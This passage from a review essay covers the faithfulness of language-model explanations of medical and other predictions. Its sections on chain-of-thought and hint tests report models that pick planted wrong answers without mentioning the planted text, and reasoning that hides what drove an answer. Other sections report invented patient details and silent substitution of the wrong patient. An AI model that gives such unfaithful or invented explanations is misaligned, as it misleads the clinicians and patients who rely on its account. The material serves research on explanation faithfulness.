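The researchers read the faulty narratives and found two main causes. One is that a language model's general knowledge overrides the contribution in the prompt. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini reversed the direction in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. In the German data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, which sounds wrong, and gpt-4o-mini never described it correctly.

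This cause is especially worrying in medicine because it tends to affect the surprising contributions that should make a doctor question the model. If a language model "corrected" the sign for asthma in the risk model from the previous section, it would produce a sensible sentence and remove the warning.

The other cause is that the language model has to justify a bad outcome even when the prompt contains no reason for it. In 33% of the school cases, all three top features pushed towards passing, yet the student's predicted risk was still above the 10% cut-off for remedial classes. Both Mistral models described strengths as weaknesses in these cases. Some students who had never failed a class were told that they had "faced challenges in the past". In the Saudi data, gpt-4o-mini changed the facts, telling employees with outside job offers that they had few.

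Health tools with low cut-offs can easily create the same situation. The heart patient in the previous section had a risk of about 34%, even though most of their results lowered the estimate. A language model asked to explain why this patient is "high risk" might attribute the label to one of those results. Adding the average output to the prompt might help, because the model could then correctly explain that the patient's risk is below average but still above the cut-off.

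### Differences between social groups

Neither cause depends directly on a person's sex, age or race, but errors can still affect some groups more than others. To find out why, the researchers generated the narratives from three versions of the prompt. One included a protected attribute, such as the person's sex or age, another left it out, and the third changed it. The classifier never used these attributes.

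Differences in faithfulness between demographic groups came mostly from people's other data. In the Saudi dataset, 53% of women but only 26% of men had one to five years of experience, the value gpt-4o-mini kept getting wrong. As a result, it gave the right direction for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. The same error affected younger employees. Relabelling them as older barely changed the model's accuracy, from 34% to 32%, so hiding their age would not have fixed the error. The study found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, none in claude-sonnet-4-6 or gpt-4.1.

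Even accurate models could include different content for different groups. In the law school data, claude-sonnet-4-6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role to the narratives of 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10%. The disclaimers took up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it did not.

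In the school data, gpt-4o-mini mentioned a student's health in 27.9% of narratives when it was poor, compared with 1.8% when it was good. Nearly half of these mentions described health as affecting the prediction, although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used it. The tone of gpt-4.1's narratives, scored from −1 to 1, averaged 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36.

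The only set-up with no significant difference between groups used the two most expensive models and left the protected attributes out of the prompts. The 100 people per dataset may have been too few to detect smaller differences. This set-up is also hard to use in health tools, because age and sex are often inputs to the classifier and a patient may need to know how they affected the result. A developer would have to rely on a more faithful model and test separately whether its narratives are equally complete and similar in tone for different patients.

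### Checking and correcting

He and Martens built a loop that detects errors in a narrative and sends it back for correction. They tested it on 100 narratives, 20 from each of five datasets, including one on diabetes and one on stroke. A checker extracts the narrative's claims, and simple code compares them with the SHAP values. The checker then reports which features have a wrong value, sign or rank, and a writer revises the text. The cycle repeats until the checker finds no errors or the loop reaches its round limit. In the main experiments, one language model served as both checker and writer, with a different prompt for each role.

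With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives containing an error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. On the diabetes and stroke data, it fell from 12 of 40 to 1. When five different language models checked the narratives and decided by majority vote, one of the full 100 still contained an error.

The gain partly reflects a poor starting point, because He and Martens began with the worst of four batches of narratives that another model had written. The same checker also guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so any error it missed would have stayed in the text uncounted. However, the mistakes that He and Martens identified were cases where the checker flagged narratives that were arguably correct. They cite earlier work in which a similar checker missed no errors.

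Weaker models needed more specific feedback. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 faulty narratives when the checker named only the feature and type of error, but 5 when the feedback also explained how to fix it. When He and Martens allowed ten rounds, most models stopped improving after two revisions.

The loop worked much less well when it included a component that suggested ways to make the text more coherent. It left 25 or 28 faulty narratives with Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the version, and more than 40 with Mistral Medium 3.1. Some suggestions grouped related features, which broke the order of importance. Others reversed a feature's direction to match common sense. Anyone who edits a narrative for readability should therefore recheck its faithfulness.

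### Clinical systems

Developers can also prevent errors by leaving less to the language model. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Ordinary code writes the parts of the explanation that list the main features, their values and whether each raises or lowers the predicted risk. The language model then writes a summary that combines these parts with clinical thresholds for 18 measurements, related terms from a standard medical vocabulary and the patient's notes.

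A second language model, rather than a person, scored 30 generated narratives and compared them with a plain written list of SHAP values. The narratives scored 0.807 out of 1 overall, against 0.558 for the list. Faithfulness scores were nearly the same (0.761 and 0.753), but the narratives did much better on usefulness (0.823 against 0.502) and on helping a reader make sense of the case (0.793 against 0.270). Because all 30 narratives were generated from the same patient data, the test can show how consistent the writing is, but not how the system performs across patients.

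Combining so many sources also makes it harder to tell what drove the prediction. NEURON's sample summary attributes a patient's low oxygen level to probable fluid in the lungs. That inference may be medically sound, but feature contributions can't establish it, and the summary doesn't separate the features behind the classifier's prediction from the language model's interpretation. Smaller models made cruder mistakes. In some runs, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the data showed neither.

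Ahmed and colleagues used human judges to check explanations of a classifier that predicts whether a mental health patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. A medical student and a graduate student each checked 100 explanations, and both found 99 correct, including on the order and direction of the SHAP values. The small models in the fairness study did far worse. Part of the gap may come from a looser check, since a feature described as the most important only had to appear at or near the top of the SHAP ranking. The explanations were also a random sample rather than only unfavourable cases.

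A high score for overall quality is weak evidence that the language model used the contributions. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 120 intensive-care admissions with and without the predicted risk and SHAP values. Another language model, whose scores closely matched those of clinicians in an earlier check, rated the reports out of 100. Adding the risk and SHAP values raised the average score by 1.2 to 5.3 points, depending on the prompt. With the most elaborate prompt, reports based only on the patient's measurements already scored 88.6. The scale measures how useful the whole report is, including its recommendations, so it would be a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful.

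Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness more directly in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*. They gave a small language model each patient's data and predicted risk of death, but not the SHAP values. The model explained 38 cases, and 14 of the explanations were automatically scored for overlap with the three largest SHAP contributions. The score runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical lists, and two lists of three that share one feature score 0.2. The average was 0.171, and half of the scored explanations shared no feature with the SHAP list.

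Zhu and colleagues also split the task into four steps: interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, considering possible diagnoses and writing the explanation. The score for use of guidelines rose from 0.143 to 0.762, while overlap with SHAP fell to 0.077. There were only 14 cases, so the fall could be due to chance. Even so, the explanations became much better grounded in medicine but no closer to what the classifier had used.

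A larger model might guess the main features more often. When the prompt in the fairness study listed the top three features, though, even the two small models mentioned 94–97% of them. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers should give a language model the contributions instead of relying on it to infer them.

### What a faithful narrative inherits

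Value, sign and rank accuracy all use the computed contributions as ground truth. He and Martens state this assumption and define faithfulness as agreement with SHAP, whether or not SHAP describes the classifier well. If SHAP and LIME rank a patient's features differently, a language model could write two conflicting narratives, each fully faithful to the method it was based on.

The contributions can also be unstable. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues slightly altered a patient's data, the new list of top SHAP features overlapped with the original by 0.748 on average. A small measurement error could therefore change which factors appear in the narrative, and both versions would get a perfect score.

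Prose can make such weaknesses harder to notice. In the earlier example, where two nearly identical blood sugar tests share credit, a chart would show three bars of almost equal length, two for blood sugar and one for BMI. A narrative that leaves out the SHAP numbers, as the published template requires, would put BMI first without showing how close the three contributions were.

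## Explanations written without sight of the classifier's workings

For an explanation without access, the language model receives no feature contributions. For the patient with a 26% risk of diabetes, it might write:

> Your fasting glucose of 118 mg/dL is above the normal range, and your BMI of 31 falls in the obese range. Both are well-known risk factors for type 2 diabetes, which is why your estimated risk is 26%.

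The medical facts are correct and would support a raised risk. But the prompt contains nothing about how the classifier reached its output, so the words "which is why" have no basis. Suppose the classifier had learned that diabetes is more common in some postcodes, and this patient's postcode accounted for almost all of the difference between the average output, 10%, and this patient's 26%. The language model would have received the same record and the same 26%, so it would have written the same text.

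### Changing the classifier and keeping its answer

The postcode example suggests testing an explanation by replacing the classifier with one that works differently but gives this patient the same answer. If the explanation doesn't change, it can't be describing how the classifier reached that answer.

For an explanation without access, the result follows from the set-up. Write $x$ for the patient's record, $f$ for the classifier and $P(E \mid x, f(x))$ for the probability that the language model writes text $E$. The classifier enters only through its answer, $f(x)$. So if another classifier $g$ gives the same answer, then

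$$P(E \mid x, f(x)) = P(E \mid x, g(x))$$

The explanation's wording may still vary, but only as much as it would between two runs with the same classifier. A more capable language model might better guess what a typical diabetes classifier relies on, but it would make the same guess about an unusual one.

A narrative should change under this test because, with the postcode classifier, SHAP would give most of the 16 points to the postcode, and the prompt would list it first. Passing shows only that the text depends on the classifier's workings, since the language model could still say that a factor raised the risk when it lowered it, or the reverse.

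Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, came close to running this test, though for another purpose. They gave GPT-3.5 a diagnosis and the patient's complaints from Russian health records, and asked it to explain why the two matched. The diagnosis came from the attending doctor in one stage and from a classifier using only the complaints in another, but the prompt had the same wording in both. In 131 of 500 cases the doctor and the classifier gave the same diagnosis, so GPT-3.5 received identical input and its two explanations differed only through random variation.

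Three other doctors judged the explanations without knowing where the diagnoses came from. In cases where all three accepted the diagnosis, they rated 80–93% of the texts about human diagnoses as error-free explanations, depending on the doctor, compared with 76–98% of those about the classifier's. Umerenkov and colleagues suspect that the attending doctors had used information beyond the complaints. If so, the texts left out part of the basis for those diagnoses, and the reviewers still accepted most of them.

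The explanations also made the doctors more willing to accept a diagnosis. In 125 instances a doctor accepted it only with the explanation, and in 35 only without. The doctors always saw the version with the explanation first, so the order may have affected the result. The study also can't show whether the extra acceptances were correct. This matters because language models can justify errors too, as they did with wrong labels in the 2026 skin-diagnosis experiments.

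### When the language model makes the prediction

A language model that makes the prediction itself has a limitation similar to the diabetes chatbot's. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that it generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no separate information about how it reached that answer.

Many models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike reasons written afterwards. But the reasoning can still omit what decided the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

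*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 14 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the stated reasoning being faithful.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran the largest recent medical test, reported in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They gave three models 8,627 multiple-choice questions, each with one misleading sentence added. The sentence was either an invented clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they then checked whether the model's visible response mentioned the added sentence.

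| Model | Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |

Leaving out the added sentence would be harmless if GPT-5.4 had ignored it, but the model chose the suggested wrong answer in 61% of the responses that left it out. In about 53% of all its responses to these questions, it gave the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. The other two models' private reasoning omitted the sentence only 2–19% of the time. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so a patient or doctor would see only the response.

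The assertion's effect depended heavily on its apparent source. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion came from an authority, 53 points more often when it had no particular source, and only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. A patient's own guess may therefore have little effect, but an old misdiagnosis in the medical record could have much more, and the response might then justify the answer with glucose and BMI alone.

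A chain of thought can also carry the influence of a misleading sentence without mentioning it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which the smallest model had reached the suggested answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each one at several points, attached the opening part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. The first 35% of the text was typically enough to make the suggested answer as likely as not when the misleading sentence had offered invented evidence, compared with 72% when it had been a bare assertion. Because these were selected cases from a small model, they don't show how often this happens.

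Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested consumer models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found similar behaviour. When a hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

Researchers disagree about how much such omissions prove. A response can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of the model's reasoning correctly. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. So it also matters whether the medical facts in an explanation are the ones that influenced the answer.

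### Comparing the stated reasons with the real ones

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured this on 30 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. They had a language model rewrite each question with one fact removed, such as the patient's vital signs, and collected 50 responses to every version. The effect of a fact $C$ is the distance between the model's answer probabilities with and without it:

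$$CE(C) = D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{-C}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

$Y$ is the answer, $x$ the original question and $x_{-C}$ the version without the fact. $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are the same. The researchers also recorded how often the explanations gave each fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often they were cited, so it is 1 when the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects and 0 when there is no relation.

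GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions, GPT-4o's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65. One question described a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32) but never appeared in its explanations, which always included her vital signs (0.07).

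In a simpler version, Afolabi and colleagues had each model support every step of its reasoning with a quotation from the question, then blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This probably understates how much the steps mattered, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could still give the same answer with one missing.

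In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed facts in medical questions. One edit turned a question about preventing acute mountain sickness into one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

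That figure is hard to interpret by itself. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of cases. Xu and colleagues argue that faithful reasoning should mention the new fact even when the answer stays the same. But if a patient's age had no bearing on the answer, a faithful explanation could leave it out.

Their other two tests are more convincing. Deleting, reordering or altering reasoning steps barely affected accuracy in most of the 14 models, and nine models did about as well without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative because it doesn't drive the answer. They call reasoning unfaithful if it also misdescribes what drove the answer. Most of the models were small, and several dated from 2023 or 2024. Newer models may depend more on their reasoning, especially for problems too hard to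 answer in one step.

### Evidence that self-explanations carry real information

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets, three of them about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer recurrence. Each model read a short profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and explained it. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a real person whose profile differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without.

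If an explanation reveals what the first model relies on, it should improve the guesses. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{\text{with}} - Acc_{\text{without}}}{1 - Acc_{\text{without}}}$$

If the second model guessed correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it would have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so even the best explanations achieved just over a third of the possible improvement.

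Mayne and colleagues also compared these self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This is close to the change-the-classifier test, because the other models have no access to what produced the original answer. Self-explanations led to better guesses, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanation of its own prediction therefore seems to contain information about that particular model, beyond general knowledge of the disease.

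But some of the explanations were badly wrong. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five guessing models were wrong after reading the explanation. For most models current at the time, the rate was 6–9%.

These results are compatible with the hint experiments. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary profiles with no planted suggestion, and the explanations only had to convey how the model weighed features such as age and chest pain. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether a response would disclose an outside influence. Language models seem to give a partly informative account of the medical features they use, but often to leave out influences that would discredit the answer. Readers can't tell from the text whether an explanation has left out such an influence.

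### Explanations of suicide risk

In *Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models*, Stern, Goh and colleagues had four models based on Llama 2 rate posts from a Reddit forum about suicide as no, low, medium or high risk. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with quotations and included four examples, with ratings and explanations by a psychology professor. In each example, the rating came before the reasons. A model that copied this format wrote its rating before any reasons, so those reasons can't have been steps towards the rating.

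The ratings were not very accurate. The best F1 score was 0.41, about the same as the 0.39 of an older, smaller model trained for the task. The explanations nonetheless read well. For one sample post, which described loneliness, trouble at school and "some thoughts of suicide", two models rated the risk medium and two rated it low, and all four gave reasons. One of the models that rated it low wrote that the person had a history of cutting, which the post didn't mention.

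Five psychology PhD students rated and explained a few posts each, and the researchers measured how many words their explanations shared with the models'. The overlap scores for whole sets of posts ranged from 0.39 to 0.53 out of 1. A professor who co-authored the study also reviewed some of the models' output. He thought the models distinguished suicidal thinking from depression but gave too little weight to previous suicide attempts and too much to self-harm without suicidal intent.

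An expert's agreement with an explanation is evidence that its reasons are clinically sound and support the rating. Shared wording between two explanations is weaker evidence, since they can use the same words and disagree about the risk. Neither shows what produced the rating. To find out whether a model had used the mention of a previous attempt, the researchers would have had to delete it from the post and see whether the rating changed. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations don't make the models interpretable and that how the models arrive at a rating is still unknown.

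### Reasons that a reader can check

An explanation might be useful even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification could help a doctor verify the diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating such explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, but warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

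I think this defence is right as far as it goes.

A glucose level of 118 is above the normal fasting range whether or not the classifier relied on it, and a reader who confirms this has a good reason to take the 26% risk estimate seriously.

An explanation helps to the extent that it leads readers to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. A language model that has to justify a label will usually produce supporting reasons, even when the label is wrong. Suppose a classifier is right in 75 cases out of 100, and the explanations convince a lay reader in 95% of the right cases and 85% of the wrong ones. The reader accepts about 71 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted answers are right, barely better than the classifier's 75%. If a doctor who checks the reasons accepts the same share of right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, 88% of the accepted answers are right.

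The defence therefore works best for readers who have the patient's record, enough medical knowledge and the time to use both. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three chatbots' replies to 30 health questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The lay people, who rated trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice, scored all three about equally well. The two groups answered different questions, but the result suggests that lay readers can't rely on their impression of a reply to judge its medical quality.

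Doctors miss errors too. In the study by Umerenkov and colleagues, at least one of the three doctors objected to 115 of 388 explanations of human diagnoses, but two or more objected to only 20. Many of the objections raised by only one doctor were valid, so a doctor working alone would probably have missed some of these errors. Readers also can't spot some errors without the original record. For example, only someone who had read the Reddit post could tell that the history of cutting was invented.

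Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that the language model present evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This would make the text less one-sided. However, only trials with clinicians, such as the radiology trial of step-by-step reasoning, can show whether reading a model's reasons improves their decisions.

A doctor also can't find a systematic fault in the classifier by checking the reasons. They could confirm that the patient's glucose and BMI justify a blood test without learning that the classifier relies on postcodes, or that it would give a neighbour with normal results nearly the same 26% risk.

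## Chatbots that answer follow-up questions about a prediction

A doctor who suspects that a classifier relies on postcodes could change the postcode in a patient's record, run the classifier again and see whether the predicted risk changes. Some chatbots let people run such tests by asking in ordinary language. Software can run the classifier on the changed record, so the language model doesn't have to guess the result.

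### From a question to a computation

Suppose a heart-risk tool estimates a risk of 18% for a patient whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) is 150. The patient asks what the risk would be at 130. The developer has given the language model a list of functions that the software can run, with a description of each and the inputs, or arguments, that it needs. The language model picks a function and fills in the arguments:

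`what_if(patient_id=42, feature="systolic_bp", value=130)`

Developers call this function calling. Ordinary code then copies the patient's record, replaces 150 with 130 and runs the classifier on the copy. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original record and $x'$ the altered copy, the change in risk is $f(x') - f(x)$. If the predicted risk falls from 18% to 15%, the change is −3 percentage points. This measures how the classifier responds to an edited record, not what treatment would achieve.

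The result can reach the patient in two ways. In a free-prose design, the software sends the 15% back to the language model, which writes the reply. In a template design, code inserts the figure into a sentence that a developer wrote in advance. A language model writing free prose can misreport the result, just as models sometimes misreport feature contributions in narratives. A template prevents this, but the reply may be stiff or miss the point of the question.

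Both designs can also fail earlier, if the language model picks the wrong function or argument. The software then returns a correct answer to a different question from the one the user asked. For example, a patient who asks about "lower" blood pressure hasn't given a figure, so the chatbot has to ask for one or choose one.

### TalkToModel and the QRISK3 interface

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022; journal version 2023), Slack, Krishna and colleagues described an early system of this kind. They trained the language model T5 to translate questions into a small command language, with operations such as selecting a group of patients, changing a feature or ranking features by importance. The software blocked ungrammatical commands, so every command could run, though it could still be the wrong one. The best version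 produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes. Its accuracy was 84.4% when the command's structure had appeared in training and 51.2% when it hadn't.

Slack and colleagues used templates for TalkToModel's answers to keep invented content out of them. The software also selected the explanation method automatically. It ran SHAP and several versions of LIME, slightly altered the features that each ranked highest, and kept the method whose top features changed the prediction most. Users therefore don't have to make a technical decision, but they also don't see that another method might have identified different factors.

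Forty-five health workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier. They used TalkToModel for half of the questions and a dashboard, a screen of charts and menus, for the other half. With TalkToModel, they answered 86.2% of the questions and got 91.8% of those answers right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. Overall, they answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard.

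The questions asked for facts about the classifier, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Someone could answer them all correctly and still be unable to tell a right prediction from a wrong one. One TalkToModel operation could help with this by describing the kinds of patient the classifier tended to get wrong. In one example, it identified a group of 53 people for whom 62.3% of predictions were wrong. A doctor whose patient belonged to that group would have good reason to disregard the prediction.

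Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2023), in *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models*, connected GPT-4 to established medical tools without extra training. One was QRISK3, a British calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In their example, GPT-4 ran QRISK3 for a patient, used the paper behind the calculator to explain why it includes certain features, and took a recommendation from national guidelines. It then ran QRISK3 again with the patient's systolic blood pressure changed to a normal value.

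GPT-4 wrote the replies in free text, but a "source" view showed which tool it had used and what input it had given. A clinician could check that a risk figure came from QRISK3 and that the blood pressure entered was correct. The evidence for the interface is a set of example conversations, which show that it can work but not how often it does.

A chatbot also repeats the errors of the prediction tool it relies on. Imrie and colleagues tested QRISK3 on about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large research study, and found that it predicted 1.94 times as many cases as occurred. For people like these, a chatbot that reported QRISK3's output accurately would, on average, give a risk almost twice as high as it should be, and the source view would show that the figure came from an approved calculator.

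### Templates against free prose

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared template replies with replies written by a language model. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had questioned a template-based system about diabetes risk or credit decisions. An OpenAI model wrote an alternative to each template reply. Its prompt contained the computed explanation and an instruction not to add anything the explanation didn't support. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated the replies from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every reply.

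Both groups found the free prose much more useful than the templates. The experts' usefulness ratings were 4.19 for the prose and 2.94 for the templates, and the lay raters' were 3.94 and 2.49. The experts rated the templates higher for factual correctness, by 4.54 to 3.82, while the lay raters' correctness scores did not differ significantly.

The largest gap was for replies about SHAP values, where the experts scored the free prose 2.35 for correctness and the templates 4.55. The original system had flipped its SHAP charts to make them easier for lay users, so that positive bars supported a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes used the usual reading and reversed the meaning. Lay raters still tended to prefer its SHAP replies.

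The size of the gap is uncertain because the study had only five SHAP exchanges and the experts often disagreed about correctness. Some of the templates were technical and clumsily worded, and better ones might have scored higher for usefulness. Even so, the readers most likely to use a health chatbot were the ones who didn't mark down the less accurate replies.

### A language model that never sees the results

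In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) tested a heart disease version of the Explainability Assistant, which uses templates for every result. Its classifier is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient's data, built from the records of 297 patients in Cleveland. The classifier was right for 80% of 60 test patients and missed a quarter of those with heart disease.

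When a user sends a message, the language model receives it along with part of the earlier conversation and descriptions of 20 functions. It must return a list of function calls and a short text saying what it will do. For a question about patient 42's prediction and the main factors behind it, the list would be `predict(patient_id=42)` and `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`, and the text would say that the chatbot is about to retrieve both. The system's own software runs the functions and displays the results in templates. The language model takes no further part in that turn, and the conversation history it receives later omits the results.

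Barbu and colleagues designed the system this way to protect patient data, since an outside company often runs the language model. Stored records and computed explanations never reach that company. The design also prevents the language model from altering a result, such as by reversing the direction of a SHAP value, because the model never receives those values.

The privacy protection is weaker for a patient than for a clinician who refers to "patient 42", because whatever the user types still goes to the outside company. A patient who asks what would happen if their blood pressure fell from 150 to 130 has told the company their current blood pressure.

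The main drawback is that the language model can't turn a result into a direct answer. One participant in the user study noticed that asking for the single most important factor tended to produce a ranked table. The language model also can't use one result to choose the next step. If a patient asks what their largest risk factor is and what would happen if it improved, the second calculation depends on the first answer, so the patient has to read the table and ask again.

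The language model also cannot detect an absurd result and correct its own mistake. A participant who worked in Estonian primary care pointed out that doctors there record cholesterol in mmol/L, while the tool uses mg/dL. If a doctor asked about a cholesterol level of 5 and the language model passed on the number without converting it, the classifier would calculate the risk for a level almost 40 times too low, unless the function rejected impossible values.

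Templates also reproduce the classifier's quirks exactly. This decision tree uses at most four yes/no questions to classify each patient, so it can give no more than 16 different risk figures. If none of the questions used for a patient concerns blood pressure, the chatbot will answer "what if my blood pressure were lower?" by saying that the risk would not change. This answer describes the classifier accurately, but it could reassure a patient with dangerously high blood pressure.

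### How often the language model picks the right function

The language model gets only one attempt at each request, so that attempt has to be right. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns. They wrote the first examples by hand, had another language model produce more, and corrected the results by hand. A turn counted as correct only if the model called the right functions with the right arguments, or made no call when none was appropriate.

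| Language model | All 343 turns | Direct request | Refers back to earlier turn | Missing argument | Conflicts with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (mixture of experts) | 89.8% | 93.9% | 71.1% | 91.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 (dense) | 89.5% | 94.9% | 94.7% | 91.2% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 82.4% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 86.7% | 73.7% | 61.8% | 53.3% |
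| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.0% | 88.8% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 70.4% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 40.0% |

The benchmark deliberately included many awkward requests and counted needless clarifying questions as failures, so the overall scores, from 72% to 90%, don't show how often users would get a wrong answer. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 failed to call a function when it should have in 5.8% of turns, and called one when it shouldn't have in 2.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 0.3% and 9.3%. Gemini's typical failure could do more harm, because it could produce a confident answer about the wrong thing, while Gemma's would make the user answer an extra question.

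The most worrying failure occurred when the user didn't specify a patient. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user. The template would then display a correctly calculated prediction and SHAP values for the wrong patient. The screen lists the function calls, so a careful reader could spot `patient_id=0`, but a busy clinician might not look.

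An app that holds only one person's record couldn't make this mistake, but it could make a similar one by choosing a blood pressure of 120 for a user who asked only about a "lower" one. As a simple safeguard, the template could repeat the arguments in plain words, for example "This is the estimate for patient 0" or "with a systolic blood pressure of 120".

When users asked about treatment, prognosis or referral, some models at times ran a series of explanation functions on the patient's data, although the results could not answer the question. The mixture-of-experts Gemma consistently declined such questions.

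### Five people and two interfaces

Barbu and colleagues also compared the Explainability Assistant with a dashboard that had the same decision tree and explanation methods. They recruited ten people and excluded five, whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct to get the payment. The remaining five were health professionals and students, including a radiotherapist and a final-year medical student. These participants used the version with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which Barbu and colleagues chose for practical reasons although it hadn't scored highest in the benchmark.

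All five participants could use either the chatbot or the dashboard to find a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chatbot. With the dashboard, all five instead named the most important feature for patients in general. The dashboard showed the two rankings close together, and two participants wrote that they weren't sure which one the question referred to.

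When asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one participant named "gemini 3.1 flash lite", which was the language model running the conversation. The predictions came from the decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake may trust a prediction because Gemini writes well, or dismiss it because chatbots invent things, although neither is evidence of whether the decision tree is right about a patient.

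With five participants, the study can show that a problem exists but provides almost no information about how common it is. A result of one person in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The chatbot's higher ratings for ease of use, clarity and understanding are also tentative, and the participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces the same. Median trust ratings were equal. None of the tasks required participants to judge whether a prediction was correct, so even a much larger version of the study couldn't have measured whether they relied on the predictions appropriately.

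### Thirty health professionals and a diabetes chatbot

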